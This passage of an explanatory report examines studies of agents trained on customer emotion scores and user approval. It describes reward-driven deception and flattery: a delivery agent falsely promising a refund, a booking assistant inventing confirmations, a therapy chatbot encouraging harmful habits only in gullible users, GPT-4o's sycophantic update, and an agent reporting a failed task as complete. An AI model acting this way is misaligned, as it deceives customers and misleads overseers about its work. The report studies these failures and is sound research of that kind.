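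The argument also weakens when customers can check the outcome immediately. A customer who asks for a password reset will try the new password within a minute, and an empty promise will annoy her while she is still in the chat. If customers could check for a refund as easily, those who did so after reply A might score −0.7 instead of 0.8. Reply B would then have the higher average score if more than about 47 percent of customers checked. A page showing only "refund pending" would not be enough, because it would look the same whether or not the money was coming.

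When an outcome takes longer to appear, the company can collect the score later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot. One learned from a simulated customer's rating right after the advice, and the other from a rating given once the simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out. The researchers then tested both with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a set requirement.

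| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. The ratings diverged only when buyers found out whether the product met their requirement. These were satisfaction ratings, not emotion scores, but the same reasoning applies to reply A, which pleases the customer only until she looks for the money.

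Finally, weak optimisation may do no harm and can even help. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the agent's replies drift from those of the original model. With the usual penalty, the best achievable mix of replies follows this rule:

new share of a reply ∝ original share × e^(sentiment ÷ β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty, and a smaller β allows more drift. If the original model answers as the shop's staff did, the rule gives these results for replies A, B and C:

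| Penalty weight β | Share of reply A | Average sentiment | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | −0.11 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.09 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.45 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.78 | 7% |

Light training mostly replaces the unhelpful reply C with B, so the agent solves more problems. Heavier training replaces B with A.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty can guarantee an improvement on the true goal, and that a stronger original correlation allows a lighter penalty. They recommend penalising changes in both an agent's actions and the situations it brings about. This could matter for reply A, which may be worded almost identically to an honest message from an agent that has sent the refund.

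*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule for stopping training early. The rule prevented the harmful decline in every case, but stopping early also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. The shop would also struggle to choose when to stop. Average sentiment rises in every row of the table, so the shop could tell that training had gone too far only from a record of who got their money back.

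## What did agents learn when trained on emotion scores?

Three teams have published detailed results from training agents on the emotions of simulated customers or users. One agent booked trains and hotels, another comforted people with personal troubles, and the third handled complaints about food deliveries. Only the booking team trained an agent on emotion alone and then checked whether it completed its users' tasks.

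### Booking trains and hotels

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* describes LUSTER, an agent from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. Its users look for restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and sights, ask for details such as a journey time, and sometimes want a booking.

The researchers first trained a language model to imitate human operators in 8,438 conversations. They also trained a second version to label the user's emotion before replying and to choose a manner for each reply, such as apologetic or enthusiastic. Reinforcement learning started from this second version.

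For the sentiment reward, the model drafted six replies to the same message, and a simulated customer reacted to each one. The replies that drew the most positive emotions earned the most reward. A separate success reward gave 80 points for completing the customer's task, took off 40 for failing and took off 1 for each of the other turns. To succeed, the agent had to give the requested information, find something that met the customer's conditions and make any booking the customer wanted.

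The team tested each version in 3,000 new simulated conversations. They also counted content errors, where the agent left selected details out of its message or added details it had not selected. They ran the whole experiment with two small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5.

| Model | Training | Tasks completed | Sentiment (−1 to 1) | Content errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Imitation only | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
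| Llama | Imitation with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Llama | Then sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Llama | Then success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Llama | Then both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |
| Phi | Imitation only | 47.2% | 0.299 | 1.73% |
| Phi | Imitation with emotion labels | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Phi | Then sentiment reward | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
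| Phi | Then success reward | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
| Phi | Then both rewards | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

With Llama, the sentiment reward made simulated customers happier, but the agent completed about a tenth fewer tasks, a fall of 5.7 percentage points. The researchers report significance only for improvements over the version trained by imitation alone, so they give no test of this fall. With 3,000 conversations per version, though, the fall is more than four times the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a difference. Chance in the test conversations is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a second training run might have turned out differently.

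With Phi, the same reward raised both sentiment and task success. The researchers mark the rise in success as significant compared with imitation alone. Compared with the version Phi started from, success rose 2.3 points, slightly less than two standard errors, so the evidence that the sentiment reward helped Phi is weaker than the evidence that it hurt Llama. The researchers suspect that different models exploit the reward in different ways. If so, a company could not assume that a sentiment reward that was harmless in one model would be harmless in another.

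They suggest that the Llama agent may have pleased the simulated customer even when its replies contained invented or incomplete information. A user who wants to reach the airport by noon might be delighted to hear of a train that arrives at 11:40, even if no such train exists. But the researchers published no sample replies from this agent, so nobody can tell from the results whether it soothed users, made things up or became careless.

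At least part of the decline may also have less troubling explanations. The sentiment reward looked only one message ahead, while completing a booking usually takes several. Reinforcement learning can also weaken habits that a model learned by imitation. The Llama agent trained only on success also made more content errors, with an increase more than half as large as under the sentiment reward.

Combining the rewards gave the highest success rate with both models, but it beat the success reward alone by only 1.1 points with Llama and 0.4 points with Phi, both less than one standard error. With Phi, sentiment was slightly lower under the combined reward than under the success reward alone. The results show that a success reward can prevent the loss seen in Llama, but they don't establish that adding a sentiment reward improves task success when an agent is already learning from success.

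### LUSTER with paid participants

The Düsseldorf team also tested three agents with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The tests left out the agent trained on sentiment alone, so it is unknown whether real users would have liked it or noticed its mistakes.

One of the three agents was EmoLoop, an earlier agent from *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) that was trained with rewards for both emotion and task success. The other two were versions of LUSTER, one trained with both rewards and one trained by imitation alone. Participants received a goal, talked to an agent, and then said whether it had given them everything they needed and how they felt.

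| Agent | Valid ratings | Participants who said the task was complete | Self-reported sentiment (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoLoop | 86 | 82.6% | 3.86 |
| Imitation only | 98 | 87.8% | 4.05 |
| LUSTER with both rewards | 99 | 90.9% | 4.22 |

The researchers report that LUSTER's lead over EmoLoop was statistically significant on both measures, but they report no significant lead over the version trained by imitation. In that second comparison, 90 of 99 participants said LUSTER had completed the task, compared with 86 of 98 for the imitation version. Even a clear difference would not have isolated the effect of emotion, because the imitation version had no reinforcement learning at all.

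In the conversation logs, LUSTER asked for missing or unclear details in 72.7 percent of conversations, compared with 53.1 percent for the imitation version. Friendly endings rose from 10.2 to 22.2 percent, while apologies and attempts to repair a mistake rose only from 18.9 to 22.0 percent. An agent that had learned mainly to soothe people would probably have apologised much more and asked fewer questions, since questions take effort to answer.

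Some of LUSTER's questions were pointless. After one participant had received the information and thanked the agent, it asked for the day of travel, the departure point and the destination. When a participant asked the imitation version why it was apologising, it answered that it was a bot, programmed to apologise even without a reason. That version had never received an emotion reward, so a habit of apologising doesn't by itself show that an agent has learned to raise its emotion reward.

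Feng and colleagues capped EmoLoop's emotion reward at zero, even when the user was satisfied, so the agent couldn't gain reward by prolonging a pleasant conversation. In LUSTER's simulated tests, EmoLoop completed 37.2 percent of tasks, compared with 35.2 percent for a similar agent without emotion, and its users' sentiment was higher. But EmoLoop also received the user's emotion as an input and chose an emotional manner for its replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect.

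### Comforting a friend

An emotion reward produced a much larger change in an experiment outside customer service. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to talk with simulated users about troubles such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. A language model played each user and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The final score was the reward.

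The average final emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 in the best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply. The user ended at the top of the scale in 42 percent of conversations, up from 2 percent, and below 10 in 9 percent, down from 76 percent. The model's other abilities changed little. Its mathematics test score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, and its programming test score rose from 26.7 to 28.0.

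Training also shifted the model's style from solutions toward empathy. The researchers had a language model rate that style from −5 (entirely focused on solutions) to +5 (entirely focused on empathy), and the score rose from below −3 to above +4. The trained model praised users more often, and its use of deep empathy, such as responding to a worry the user had only hinted at, rose more than eightfold. It rarely gave advice at any point in training.

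In a service agent, this change would look like the predicted shift from solving problems to soothing customers. But the researchers had told the model to do something close to that. In training, they told it that it was chatting with a friend and that its goal was to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

The simulated users had hidden goals, and half of the 500 training scenarios called mainly for emotional support:

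| What the simulated user wanted | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agreement that they were not at fault | 66 |
| Deep empathy | 64 |
| Someone to listen | 63 |
| Praise for what they had done | 57 |
| Help with reflecting on themselves | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the problem | 66 |
| An analysis of other people's motives | 60 |
| Advice on overcoming a difficulty | 58 |

Only about one user in eight wanted advice, so a model that rarely gave any was mostly doing what its users wanted. But the customer with the double charge wants her $80 back, and a sympathetic conversation about why it happened would be a poor substitute.

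The reward also seems to have taught the model when advice was welcome. Early in training, the user's emotion score typically fell by about 4 points after the model gave advice. By the end, the score rose after the best version gave advice, though it still did so rarely. This supports using emotion rewards, since they can discourage premature advice without suppressing useful advice.

A language model also rated the agents' solutions on a scale of 1 to 5. All four versions in the main experiment improved, but another version, trained with a more demanding simulated user, got worse. A version that replied without first writing out its reasoning scored highest, at 3.77. These scores are hard to interpret as evidence of problem solving because they partly measured whether a suggestion suited the user's mood. An agent could earn a 4 by suggesting a cup of hot tea to someone with little energy,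 and the description of a 5 included returning to companionship when the user didn't need advice.

Wang and colleagues report that the versions that did not write out their reasoning also tended to settle on safe, generic reassurance such as "You're not alone". This fits the prediction that an emotion reward can produce empty comfort, but it is somewhat at odds with the high mark one of these versions received for its solutions. The experiment also had nothing like the shop's payment system to show whether anyone's problem was solved.

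### Complaints about food deliveries

The experiment by Gao and colleagues at Meituan is closer to the double-charge case, because its simulated customers want compensation and the agent can give them something of value. The customers complain about late deliveries, cold or damaged food and missing items. The agent can talk, report a problem or issue one voucher per conversation, but it cannot give a refund or send a new order.

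The agent's reward included the simulated customer's final satisfaction score, which combines resolution and emotion. It also included a penalty for issuing a voucher and another language model's score for the agent's conduct in each reply. The researchers wanted the agent to issue vouchers in fewer than 30 percent of conversations.

They did not measure resolution separately. They reported that the trained agents finished 100 percent of conversations, but a conversation counted as finished if the agent used the right output format and obeyed fixed rules such as the limit of one voucher, even if the customer still had no meal.

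The results for the smaller of their two models, Qwen2.5-7B, in the harder of two test settings show how voucher use changed with training:

| Version | Conversations with a voucher | Customer satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.5% | 2.13 |
| Trained by imitation | 41.7% | 2.00 |
| Rewarded for conduct only | 41.2% | 2.42 |
| Rewarded for conduct and satisfaction | 38.8% | 2.60 |
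| The same, with a fixed voucher penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| The same, with an adjustable penalty | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The researchers' figures do not support their explanation of the 38.8 percent, which is that an agent maximising satisfaction naturally hands out too much compensation when nothing discourages it. The untrained model issued vouchers twice as often as the agent trained on satisfaction, and the model trained by imitation issued them slightly more often. Adding satisfaction to the conduct reward did not increase voucher use either. The model was already overspending before it was trained on satisfaction, and the satisfaction reward failed to bring the spending below the limit.

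The differences between the trained versions are also uncertain. Each test ran each of 80 simulated customers three times, for 240 conversations. The agent issued about 93 vouchers without the penalty and 74 with the adjustable penalty, a difference of slightly less than two standard errors. The much smaller difference between 41.2 and 38.8 percent could easily be chance.

The version without a penalty also doesn't show what an agent would spend if satisfaction were its only reward, because the conduct score already discouraged needless concessions. A reply could lose all its marks on business rules for offering a voucher before the agent had enough information about the complaint.

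Giving vouchers also seems to have been a poor way to please these customers. Four large models that had received no training for the task issued vouchers in 70 to 93 percent of conversations, yet their average customer satisfaction scores were between 1.73 and 2.18. In the harder setting, most simulated customers insisted on a full refund and rejected alternatives such as vouchers. Concessions might have earned an agent much more reward if it could have offered cash.

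### The adjustable penalty

A fixed penalty is difficult to set because one that is too low has no effect on the agent, while one that is too high leads it to withhold vouchers from people who should have them. With the fixed penalty in this experiment, the agent issued vouchers less often than the budget allowed, and satisfaction was lower than with no penalty.

Gao and colleagues therefore let the training program change the penalty after each batch of conversations. The excess is the share of conversations with a voucher minus the 30 percent limit, so it is negative when the agent spends less than its budget:

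new penalty = old penalty + a × excess + b × total excess so far + c × change in excess

The first term after the old penalty reacts to current overspending. The second keeps raising the penalty if small overspending continues for a long time. The third strengthens the penalty when spending starts to climb and eases it when spending falls. The program also keeps the penalty between zero and 5. Engineers call this kind of rule a PID controller, and similar rules keep ovens at a set temperature.

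Suppose that a is 1, b and c are each 0.5, and the penalty is 0.20. The agent issues vouchers in 36 percent of conversations in the first batch and 40 percent in the second. The excess is now 0.10, the total excess is 0.16, and the change is 0.04. The penalty rises by 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.20, to 0.40. A voucher must now improve the rest of the reward by more than 0.40 to be worth issuing. If the rate drops to 25 percent in the next batch, the penalty falls to about 0.33.

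In training, an agent with a 30 percent limit on vouchers settled at about 28 percent. With a 20 percent limit, the agent cut back and then began to issue more vouchers again. The penalty rose sharply a second time, and the rate settled near 20 percent. Control was less exact in the final tests, where the 7B agent slightly exceeded the 30 percent limit in the harder setting and reached 34.6 percent in the easier one. A larger 14B version stayed within the limit in both settings and also had the most satisfied customers, with averages of 3.05 and 3.21.

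### A promise the agent could not keep

A penalty on vouchers cannot catch a false promise of a refund, like the one in a sample conversation that Gao and colleagues published. A customer complains about dry food, refuses to send a photo and demands a refund. The trained 7B agent asks again for a photo, then gives in and writes, "I will initiate the refund process immediately." Under its instructions, it cannot make refunds and must not promise solutions it cannot deliver.

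This is very close to reply A in the double-charge case. The message sounds helpful, avoids the voucher penalty, and leaves the customer expecting money that the agent has no power to send. The researchers interpret the conversation more favourably. In their view, the agent refuses to give compensation without evidence and passes the refund request on for review. The agent could report issues to a team, but a customer would be unlikely to understand its message as a report.

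The language model that evaluated the conversation gave it 12 out of 12 for logic. Under the scoring rules for that category, an agent that promises a refund gets zero for truthfulness, so the evaluator should have deducted a point. The conduct score used in training was also supposed to penalise false promises. Neither check is reliable if the model doing the checking can miss such an obvious case.

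The customer who received the false promise rated the conversation only 2 out of 5. In another sample, a larger model trained only by imitation told a customer who wanted a refund that it could not give one, and the customer rated that conversation 1. The theory would predict the higher rating for the false promise, but the two conversations involved different customers and different models. They show that the problem can occur, but not how often it does or whether the reward caused it.

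### Results on tasks with a checkable outcome

Gao and colleagues also tested their agents on τ²-bench, a public test in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The agent can use software tools to look up and change records. In the retail and airline tests, however kind the agent is, it passes a task only if the database ends up in the correct state and it has told the customer everything necessary.

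| Model and training | Retail tasks passed | Airline tasks passed | Telecoms tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 14.4% | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| 7B, imitation | 15.8% | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 21.1% | 24.0% | 14.9% |
| 14B, untrained | 44.7% | 16.0% | 17.5% |
| 14B, imitation | 43.9% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 47.4% | 28.0% | 24.6% |

The agents had trained on food-delivery complaints, so they were not simply repeating what they had practised. Reinforcement learning produced better results than imitation in all six comparisons. If the satisfaction reward had taught the agents to comfort customers instead of helping them, these scores should have fallen.

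In one retail task, a customer wants to return headphones, a watch and a vacuum cleaner, which she calls a "cleaner". The 14B agent trained by imitation finds the right order but fails to recognise the vacuum cleaner in it as the item she means. She gives up on returning it and accepts a return of the other two items. The agent reports that the task is complete, but the test marks it as a failure. The agent trained by reinforcement learning returns all three.

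The improvement cannot be credited to the satisfaction reward alone, because the training also included the conduct score and the voucher penalty. The agents still failed most tasks. All three experiments trained small models, far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. Those stronger models might be better both at solving people's problems and at pleasing people without solving them.

### Did the agents learn to placate people?

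The Llama result is the best evidence that rewarding sentiment alone can harm a service agent. Simulated customers became happier, as the reward's designers intended, but the agent's task success fell. Theory predicts this pattern, but the fall alone does not show that the agent was placating customers. Showing that would require evidence that it had replaced useful actions with apologies, empty promises or similar replies, and the Düsseldorf team did not publish that analysis for the agent trained on sentiment alone.

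The evidence on particular shortcuts is mixed. Meituan's results show no sign that a satisfaction reward increases needless concessions, at least when the agent can offer only vouchers and must follow rules of conduct. The false refund promise is a clear example of false assurance, but it comes from a single conversation. Tencent's agent learned to reassure users a lot, but in a setting where reassurance was often the right response. LUSTER asked paid participants more questions and sometimes kept asking after they had said thank you, rather than closing conversations early.

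One experiment suggests that language models can learn such shortcuts from satisfaction scores even without further training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave models a memory of past actions and the feedback each had received, followed by a new request. They wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 percent of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that resembled past successes but harmed the user or the company.

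In the service example, the memory linked refunds with good feedback, and the agent began offering refunds nobody had asked for. In a medical example, reassurance had worked well before, so the agent comforted a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers designed these memories to make a shortcut tempting, so the 60 percent is not an estimate of how often agents would take one in normal use. Still, the medical case is an unusually clear example of placating, and it came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model than those in the training experiments.

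The training results moderately support the claim that sentiment is unsafe as the only reward, and weakly support the claim that agents trained on it will learn to placate customers. They count against the view that any use of emotion in a reward makes an agent worse at solving problems. LUSTER, when trained on both sentiment and task success, completed more tasks than its imitation-trained version, and Meituan's agents improved on tasks whose outcomes could be checked against a database. Both systems were also rewarded for something other than the customer's mood.

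## Does rewarding users' approval produce flattery and deception?

The published experiments with emotion rewards used small models and simulated customers. The closest evidence from large models and real users comes from approval signals such as hearts and thumbs. Meta and OpenAI have both trained widely used chatbots on these signals and described the results.

These signals are deliberate, unlike detected emotions, but few people send them. About one in a thousand messages from Meta's chatbot receives a heart, while an emotion detector can score everything a customer writes. The few who react may also be unrepresentative, like the customers who fill in surveys.

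### Hearts at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more hearts from users. They say their method would also work with other signals, including the sentiment of the user's next message. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

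Hearts are too rare to reward each reply directly, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. They used a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts. The chatbot learned from the model's predictions. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average prediction tracked changes in the real rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

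The team then trained three versions of a large Llama model. It rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight on predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned each user to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
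|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller weight and 28 percent with the larger one. The 28 percent increase is well beyond what chance would explain. The 9.7 percent increase is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 19 percent. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

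The helpfulness scores come from a model that predicts annotators' preferences, which the researchers ran on a fixed set of prompts. They do not show whether people in the live test found the answers less useful. Han and colleagues report drops of 4 and 16 percent, but percentages mean little on a scale without a natural zero. The model learned from pairs of answers, and for such models the difference between two scores has a more useful interpretation:

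chance that annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−difference)

By this formula, annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 52 percent of the time with a drop of 0.07, and about 56 percent of the time with a drop of 0.25. The loss is modest, but it grows with the weight on hearts.

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

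### Why a goodbye earned a heart

Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", as the original. They also tended to close conversations. In one high-scoring reply to a greeting, the model said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, including when a user typed gibberish or just "ok".

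Users often end a good conversation by giving a heart. The heart attaches to the last message, even if the useful answer came three messages earlier. In the training data, messages with "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, which taught the chatbot to say goodbye.

The way Meta combined its rewards may have made this easier. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the chatbot's replies to the prompts used for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is also helpful enough.

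Goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts, though. If the extra replies with "bye" earned hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, the rise in such replies from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would increase hearts by only about 2 percent, compared with the 28 percent Meta observed. The count misses farewells without the word "bye", but the warmer tone probably mattered more than goodbyes did.

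An agent could exploit a similar pattern in customer service. Yom-Tov and colleagues found that customers' sentiment tends to rise during a chat, so the closing messages often have the best emotion scores. An agent that treated closing as the cause of those scores would end chats sooner. When the customer with the double charge wrote "ok" after the agent logged her complaint, the Meta chatbot trained most heavily to earn hearts might well have replied with a goodbye.

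Asking fewer questions could also do more harm in customer service than in casual chat. Some follow-up questions are only a polite habit, but a service agent needs to ask others to find the right order or discover that a customer has a second problem.

### Bookings that never happened

Meta's chatbot became warmer and hastier, but the live test did not measure whether it lied. Earlier, in 2024, Williams and colleagues tested in simulation whether rewarding an agent for users' approval could teach it to deceive. Of their four settings, the booking assistant is the closest to customer service.

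A simulated user asks the assistant to book a restaurant, hotel, flight or event. The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. A language model playing the user then rates the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs-up and those with the lowest as thumbs-down.

Before training, the assistant usually admitted the problem. For example, it told a user who wanted a film festival pass that there was a slight technical issue. Simulated users tended to rate such admissions badly. After training, the assistant told the same user that a pass was available for $50, although the tool had returned no such information. It also told a couple celebrating their anniversary that it had reserved a table at a restaurant, although the reservation system was down and the error message included an explicit warning against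 giving false information.

The assistant also learned to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the user should book at all. Harmful behaviour emerged across Williams and colleagues' four settings within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. A model trained in another setting, where it gained approval by encouraging risky choices, also consistently lied about bookings.

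This is the clearest example of false assurance from training on approval. The couple can't tell a false confirmation from a true one until they arrive at the restaurant, so even users who aren't gullible can give the lie a good rating.

However, the experiment made lying unusually attractive because the tool kept failing, so an honest assistant could never please users by completing a booking. If the tool worked 95 percent of the time, the assistant would have far fewer chances to learn to lie, though lying would still earn more reward than admitting the failure whenever the tool failed.

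The users were all simulated. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were judging answers rather than seeking help with their own problems, but the study makes it harder to dismiss the booking result as a quirk of simulated users.

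### Singling out users who can be misled

In another setting, Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot on simulated users who were tempted by harmful habits such as gambling or drinking. Some users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging the habit, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while treating the others appropriately.

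For example, the researchers gave one trained agent two versions of a chef who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The agent had information identifying one version as independent and the other as gullible. It praised the independent chef for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible chef that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

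The training method helps explain why so few users were enough. Each round collected 160 conversations per environment and kept the ten highest-rated as good examples. About three of the 160 would involve gameable users, and if flattering them earned very high ratings, all three could be among the ten.

The agent also needs some way to recognise these users. In the 2 percent test, its notes included character traits that identified them. In later tests with equal numbers of each type, the agent could learn to use even an arbitrary clue, such as whether a user liked red or blue. It made more mistakes when the starting information was identical and it had to work out the type from the conversation. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

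The published conference version of the paper makes the more cautious claim that an agent "can learn" through training to target such a small group, depending partly on how easily it can identify them. Many service agents can see a customer's past contacts, which may reveal who accepts a promise without checking it.

### Remedies with mixed results

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. This made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data.

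They then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before the agent could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. The filter stopped the booking assistant from giving false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead. It told the film festival user that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first.

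The filter had access to the booking error, and its instructions from the researchers described hiding errors as a form of deception, but it still missed many of these replies. Each reply might pass as considerate advice because the user himself had raised the worry about subtitles. The only sign of a problem was the booking error, which made the advice convenient.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. Training did not change the booking assistant's scores on two tests of flattery and one of toxic language. Mixing in safe examples improved the therapy chatbot's test scores, but the chatbot continued to encourage harmful habits, so a company that relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

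Later research found less uniform results. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) covers 11 models trained in three of the same settings, leaving out the booking assistant. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more each model exploited these users than the other users, and compared this difference with the model's size.

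In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less (rank correlation −0.84). They exploited them more in a general advice setting (0.81) and a political one (0.72). Further tests traced the difference between the therapy and advice settings to the chatbot's role and the available clues. Larger models were more careful when told that they were therapists and that a user was vulnerable. Without such warnings, they were better at detecting that a user wanted validation and supplying it. A service agent told only to be friendly and helpful is closer to the advice setting.

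The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from what it was already fairly likely to write. Williams and colleagues picked the best conversations from a large pool, so a rare but well-rated lie was more likely to enter the training data. Two models without prior safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, which suggests that safety training protects a model mainly by making harmful replies rare.

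Harmful replies did not always get more approval. In the therapy and advice settings, asking the user a question also tended to raise the reward, the opposite of what happened with Meta's hearts. Which shortcut raises the reward therefore depends on who gives the approval and when.

Researchers have since tried other remedies. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists signals from a model's self-monitoring and rewards aimed specifically at deception.

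### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered a similar problem when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

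The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI had considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users can favour agreeable answers.

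This is weaker evidence about cause than Meta's experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it published no comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs reward. But the case shows how such a model can pass a company's checks. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions, and none of its release checks tested for sycophancy.

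One measure in OpenAI's trials with users is the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. A shop that trained an agent on emotion scores and then judged it by its average emotion score would have the same problem.

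After the rollback, OpenAI admitted in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It then said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when trials with users looked good. It also planned to let volunteers test some models before release. The posts date from the days after the rollback and contain no results by which to judge these commitments.

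### Training a warm tone directly

Rewarding approval made Meta's chatbot more cheerful, and rewarding emotion scores made Tencent's agent more empathetic. A warmer tone might be harmless if the content stayed the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether warmth training changes the content in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They trained models to imitate warm replies, without an emotion reward or approval signal.

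The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o itself. They then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

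The original models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 35 percent of questions, depending on the task. The warm models made more mistakes on all four tasks, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. The gap also changed with what users revealed about themselves:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
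|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

For example, a user might write that she feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model was more likely to sympathise and agree. In customer service, a sad customer might mistakenly say that the warranty covers water damage.

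Sadness widened the gap, but anger and happiness did not significantly change it. The anger result matters for customer service because many customers arrive annoyed. The warm models still made more errors with angry users than the original models did.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations. When they trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone did not explain the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

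Those standard results resemble Tencent's, where training on emotion scores barely changed the model's scores in mathematics and programming. Such scores are weak evidence that an agent will correct a sad customer's mistake.

Merely instructing a model to be warm had similar effects, but they were weaker and less consistent. The size of the problem in real products is uncertain, because people may rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message. A service agent that can look up the warranty may also be less likely to agree with a customer's mistaken claim than a model that answers from memory.

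### From approval to emotion scores

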